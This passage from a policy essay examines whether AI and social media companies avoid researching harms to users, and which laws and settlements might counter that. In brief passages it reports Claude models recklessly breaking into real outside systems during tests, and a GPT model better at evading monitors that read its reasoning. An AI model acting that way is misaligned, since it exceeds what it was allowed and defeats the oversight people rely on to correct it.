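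The allegation is more than a rumour, because it rests on four sources and a named employee's message. But it is about research on the economy, including jobs that AI might replace, rather than research on harm to users. It is also about whether research gets published, and a company that mainly feared leaks would gain more by never doing the study. The allegation therefore fits a desire to protect the company's reputation and political standing better than a fear of leaks.

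### Unfavourable findings that companies have published

AI companies also publish some unflattering results. By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The owners of those systems might have revealed the break-ins anyway, but nobody outside Anthropic could have forced it to publish this criticism of its models.

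That same month OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves New AI Model After Internal Safety Tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that the successor was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's decision to publish that result suggests it was not determined to avoid damaging records.

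OpenAI has been less forthcoming about users, but it has published some research. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate shows how many users may be in danger, but not whether ChatGPT helps or harms them. Finding that out would require following people over time or running an experiment. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the results of a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, so the trial could not show that heavy use was the cause.

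These examples suggest that AI companies are more candid about how their models behave than about how their products affect people. TechDefused quotes Kate Blocker, who directs research at the nonprofit Children and Screens, as saying that AI firms study model behaviour and alignment, but that there is "a significant gap" in research on how chatbots affect children's development.

Fear of lawsuits could produce this imbalance, since a finding that a model evades its monitors gives few people grounds to sue, while a finding that heavy use makes teenagers dependent could help thousands of people sue. But the imbalance could also arise because studying users is more expensive and difficult than testing models. Engineers can repeat a test of a model thousands of times in a day, whereas a study of teenagers takes months, needs their parents' consent, and may still not separate the chatbot's effects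 from everything else in their lives.

### Studies that never began

Counting publications cannot settle whether leak risk leads AI companies to stop studying their own harms, because outsiders can read a study only if someone proposes it, managers approve it, and researchers finish it and get permission to publish. For example, two companies might each publish two unfavourable studies in a year, and outsiders would not know that researchers proposed three studies at one company and 30 at the other, where the lawyers refused most of them.

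Companies also have reasons to withhold research other than hiding harm. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail can help an attacker get past them. Published usage data can expose private conversations and reveal business plans to rivals. Preparing a study for publication takes researchers away from other work.

Which results a company withholds is partial evidence of its motive. A company protecting its usage data would withhold good news as well as bad, while one that feared embarrassment or liability would withhold mostly bad news. Wired's sources describe the second pattern. Outsiders would still need the company's internal messages to distinguish a fear of leaks from ordinary public relations.

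Strauss and colleagues, Allmendinger and colleagues, and Wired's sources do not identify any study that an AI company dropped because it might leak. The claim that OpenAI or Anthropic has done so is inferred from their incentives and Meta's behaviour. Meta also develops AI, but Sattizahn's account of blocked studies concerns virtual reality, not chatbots.

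## Rules meant to keep the research going

Lawmakers can counter the incentive to avoid studying harms without knowing how many studies AI companies have dropped. They can make it safer for workers to report a cancelled study, require companies to look for harm, or reduce the penalties companies face for harms they find through honest research. They can also give outside researchers access to company data, so that research depends less on what companies choose to study.

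### Safer whistleblowing

A manager who cancels a study counts on the researchers to keep quiet about it. Whistleblower laws make their silence less certain by barring the employer from punishing them for talking.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI companies whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a breach of the act or a catastrophic danger. A danger is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1bn of damage. The act would not help a researcher whose manager had cancelled a survey on teenagers' dependence on a chatbot. California's general whistleblower law might help her, but only if she had reason to think the company was breaking a law, and cancelling a survey is usually legal.

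The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, but EU law regulates more of what these companies do. The directive covers breaches of product safety, consumer protection and data protection law and, from August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they pose to minors, so an order not to study those risks could breach the act. The European Commission has accepted anonymous tips about DSA breaches since April 2024.

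In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to deal with a serious danger to public health or safety, which could include harm to users. The bill had not passed either chamber by the end of 2025, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

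Protection from punishment may not be enough to make people speak up. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Between 57% and 67% of them suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered career damage, with the first range allowing for missing information. Beri and Baker recommend banning retaliation and creating a central office for AI tips that would pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty, perhaps the 10% to 30% that American financial regulators pay. The office would also accept anonymous tips and advise people unsure whether they had seen a breach. Money was a motive in 27% of the cases, although rewards were rarely available, and at least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons.

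Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample contains only people who reported, most of them famous. The sample is weak evidence about what would have persuaded their silent colleagues to speak up.

This kind of reward is a share of a penalty, so it also depends on there being a penalty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a maximum fine of $1m for a frontier developer's first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Even a 30% share of that would be only $300,000, whereas the same share of the $375m a jury ordered Meta to pay New Mexico would have been $112.5m. A company usually pays no penalty for cancelling a study it wasn't required to do, so researchers who reported the cancellation would get no reward.

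Safer whistleblowing could also backfire, because a damaging finding would be more likely to leak and the company would have more reason not to produce one. But an order not to study would also be more likely to leak. The first effect can be stronger, as with the invented company in the earlier worked example. Suppose a new law raises the chance that a finding leaks from 10% to 20%. If refusing to study carries no penalty, the study's value falls from +$1m to −$1m and the company drops it.

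If a court can impose the $60m penalty for wilful blindness, and the law also doubles the chance of that from 10% to 20%, skipping the study costs 0.4 × 0.2 × 60 = $4.8m, while doing it costs $1m. Studying is then better by $3.8m, compared with $3.4m before the law. The law would not change this advantage if the penalty for refusing to study were $50m, the same as the loss from an exposed finding. Whistleblower protection is therefore likely to discourage research where ignorance goes unpunished and encourage it where courts punish ignorance heavily.

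Meta's executives tightened control over research after Haugen's leak, but whistleblowers also revealed in 2025 that the company had blocked studies. Whistleblowers cannot, however, reveal studies that employees were too afraid to propose.

A report to a regulator may also damage a company less than a leak to a newspaper. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80% had gone outside it by their last report. A company that deals with the first report may avoid later ones.

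### A duty to look for harm

If the law requires a company to disclose only what it knows, the company can comply by knowing very little. Polinsky and Shavell's model shows why such a duty can discourage research unless the law also requires companies to do the research.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years, so a platform that told its staff to write nothing down about these assessments would break the law. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and publish reports, from which they may remove confidential information. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

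The weakness of the DSA's risk assessments is that each company designs its own. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared Meta's and TikTok's risk reports with their internal data, and its findings suggest that a platform can publish a reassuring report while its staff hold worse figures. The DSA also covers a chatbot only if it is part of a large platform or counts as a large search engine.

American laws on frontier AI mainly address catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers must therefore look for these risks, though largely by methods they choose. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The RAISE Act will require similar frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will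 also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

SB 53 covers catastrophes such as those involving biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. A chatbot that made a million people lonelier would not count as one. The New York and Illinois laws resemble California's, so the reports and audits they require are unlikely to fill this gap. The three laws may widen the existing imbalance in AI companies' research, because they give companies a legal reason to test models for catastrophic risks but no similar reason to study users.

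Another California law, SB 243, comes closer to requiring research on user harm. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the data. These counts will show how often people in distress use the chatbots, but not whether the chatbots help or harm them.

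A broader American law requiring companies to study their users may be unconstitutional. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that required online companies to report on whether their designs could expose children to harmful material. The court thought the rule probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on controversial speech. A legislature might avoid this problem by requiring narrower measurements, such as hours of use at night.

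### What Meta must do

In a settlement, Meta can also accept duties that a legislature might struggle to impose. On 26 August 2026 it agreed to pay the states up to $17.1bn. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $5bn of this depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable obligations. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reports that a federal judge entered the consent judgment the day Meta agreed to it.

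The settlement requires monitoring by an independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of state attorneys general will choose. The auditor can see raw data, internal documents and communications to check that Meta has made the agreed changes. The audits will last five years, according to Bracy in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but it does not otherwise have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

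The public may learn little from the audits. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. The California Attorney General also lists a ban on misleading statements about Meta's safety features. Meta can comply with the ban by saying less in public, without learning anything new about its users.

The main reported terms require some measurement but do not include a general duty to study harm. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. Project Horton, the study that Savage says Meta dropped, addressed the same problem in virtual reality. Meta also says the settlement will establish an independent research foundation, which will receive Meta data from users who consent. Scientific American reports that the foundation will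 study teenagers' well-being online. If the foundation controls its own budget and Meta gives it useful data, it could do studies that no Meta manager can cancel.

How the states won these terms could still discourage research elsewhere. The privacy group EPIC says the states' case relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, which they obtained through discovery. But the states also accused Meta of hiding what it knew. *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports Béjar's testimony that internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted publicly. Meta denied the states' allegations. Publishing those results would have weakened the charge of concealment.

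New Mexico Courts' *Final FOFCOL and Judgment of the Court* (2026) requires less monitoring of Meta but more public disclosure. Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused to appoint a child safety monitor because the state's plan was too vague. He compared Meta to a polluting factory and objected that the monitor would have decided which pollutants to measure, how much of each to allow, and whether the factory should make something else. Meta must instead file a progress report with the court every six months for five years. In *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, Swift (2026) treats the states' auditor as something New Mexico failed to get.

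Biedscheid ordered Meta to show users information about risks and to measure a few specific things, but not to study emotional harm. For example, Meta must report the rate at which it detects new images of child sexual abuse and improve that rate by at least 5% over the five years. It must also try to build a model that predicts which users are under 13. The judge acknowledged that children's privacy law makes this harder by restricting the data Meta could use to train the model. Meta plans to appeal, according to Gil, and the five years will not run during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

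Meta had expressed surprise that teenagers did not use its chatbots as instructed. Biedscheid answered in the judgment that harmful or mischievous use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". If other judges agree, an AI company will gain less from avoiding research, because a court may hold it responsible for a danger it should have foreseen, even if it never studied that danger.

### Protection for honest self-study

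Lawmakers could also reduce how much a bad finding hurts a company. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived or reduced penalties for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. The agency does not keep the audits secret. In the worked example, halving the loss from an exposed finding about a problem the company had fixed was enough to make the study worthwhile again.

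Studies of the EPA's self-audit policy have found mixed results. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that companies mostly used it to report minor violations, such as poor record-keeping. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported themselves and committed to self-policing went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them. Leniency for self-reporting therefore seems to work best when a company thinks the regulator might find the problem anyway. No regulator checks whether chatbots make users lonelier, so an AI company would have less reason to report it.

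American aviation rules protect individuals who report safety problems. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people will report when they trust the system. It is harder to say how many crashes the program has prevented, because aircraft and training also improved.

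SB 53 contains a weaker version of this idea. The state does not have to release companies' incident reports under its public records law, and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. But there are so few frontier AI companies that readers may easily guess which one a summary describes. The exemption also does not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy of a report.

US law goes further in medicine by keeping some safety analysis out of court. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals share analyses of their errors with specialist organisations without having to hand them over to people who sue. In 2019, the federal health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with such an organisation, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. This is good evidence that hospitals use the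 protection, but not that fewer patients are hurt.

The main objection to these rules is that injured people lose evidence. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the family of a woman who had suffered a severe brain injury asked a Florida hospital for its incident reports. The hospital argued that the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 made many of them confidential. Florida's Supreme Court ruled for the family, because state law already required hospitals to keep the reports and gave patients a right to see them.

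This objection applies more strongly to social media. Patients can still use their medical records, which the 2005 act does not make secret. A teenager has no such record of how Instagram affected her, and the company's survey may be the only evidence that many others had the same experience. A law that kept the survey secret could end her case. Chatbot users may have saved conversations as evidence, but keeping company research secret would still hide evidence of slow harms such as dependence.

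A safer rule would reduce the penalty for a company that publishes a finding and fixes the problem, while leaving the study available to anyone who sues. American courts already apply a narrow version under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which generally bars a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective. The rule protects the improvement but not necessarily the study that led to it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers some immunity if they published technical details about their models. But the bill concerns professionals who use AI to serve clients, so it would not encourage research on teenagers who talk to chatbots at home.

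### Data for outside researchers

Wagner's "immunity for ignorance" depends on nobody else having the evidence. If independent researchers can find a harm, a company gains less by not studying it and may prefer to find it first.

Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers approved by national regulators request internal data from the largest platforms. A platform can object that a request threatens trade secrets or security, but the regulator decides. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120m, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

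Biedscheid's order also requires Meta to maintain its Content Library, a research database, and lets university oversight boards, rather than Meta, decide who may use it and which projects have merit. These boards usually check whether research is ethical, so they may be slow or reluctant to judge its merit. The library contains mainly public posts, so researchers can use it to see what people posted on Instagram, but not everything a particular teenager saw.

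Researchers who rely on a company's data must trust the company to supply it correctly. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its American users. Outside researchers could easily miss such an error, so an auditor should check the data as well as the rules for access.

Chatbot users can help researchers without the company's permission, because many services let them download their own conversations. In 2024, the WildChat project published a million conversations from people who had agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Volunteers like these may differ from typical users, and lonely or distressed people may be less willing to share what they wrote. Outsiders can also run some experiments, such as paying people to stop using a chatbot for a month. But only the company can change the chatbot for a random half of its users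 and compare their outcomes with those of the other half.
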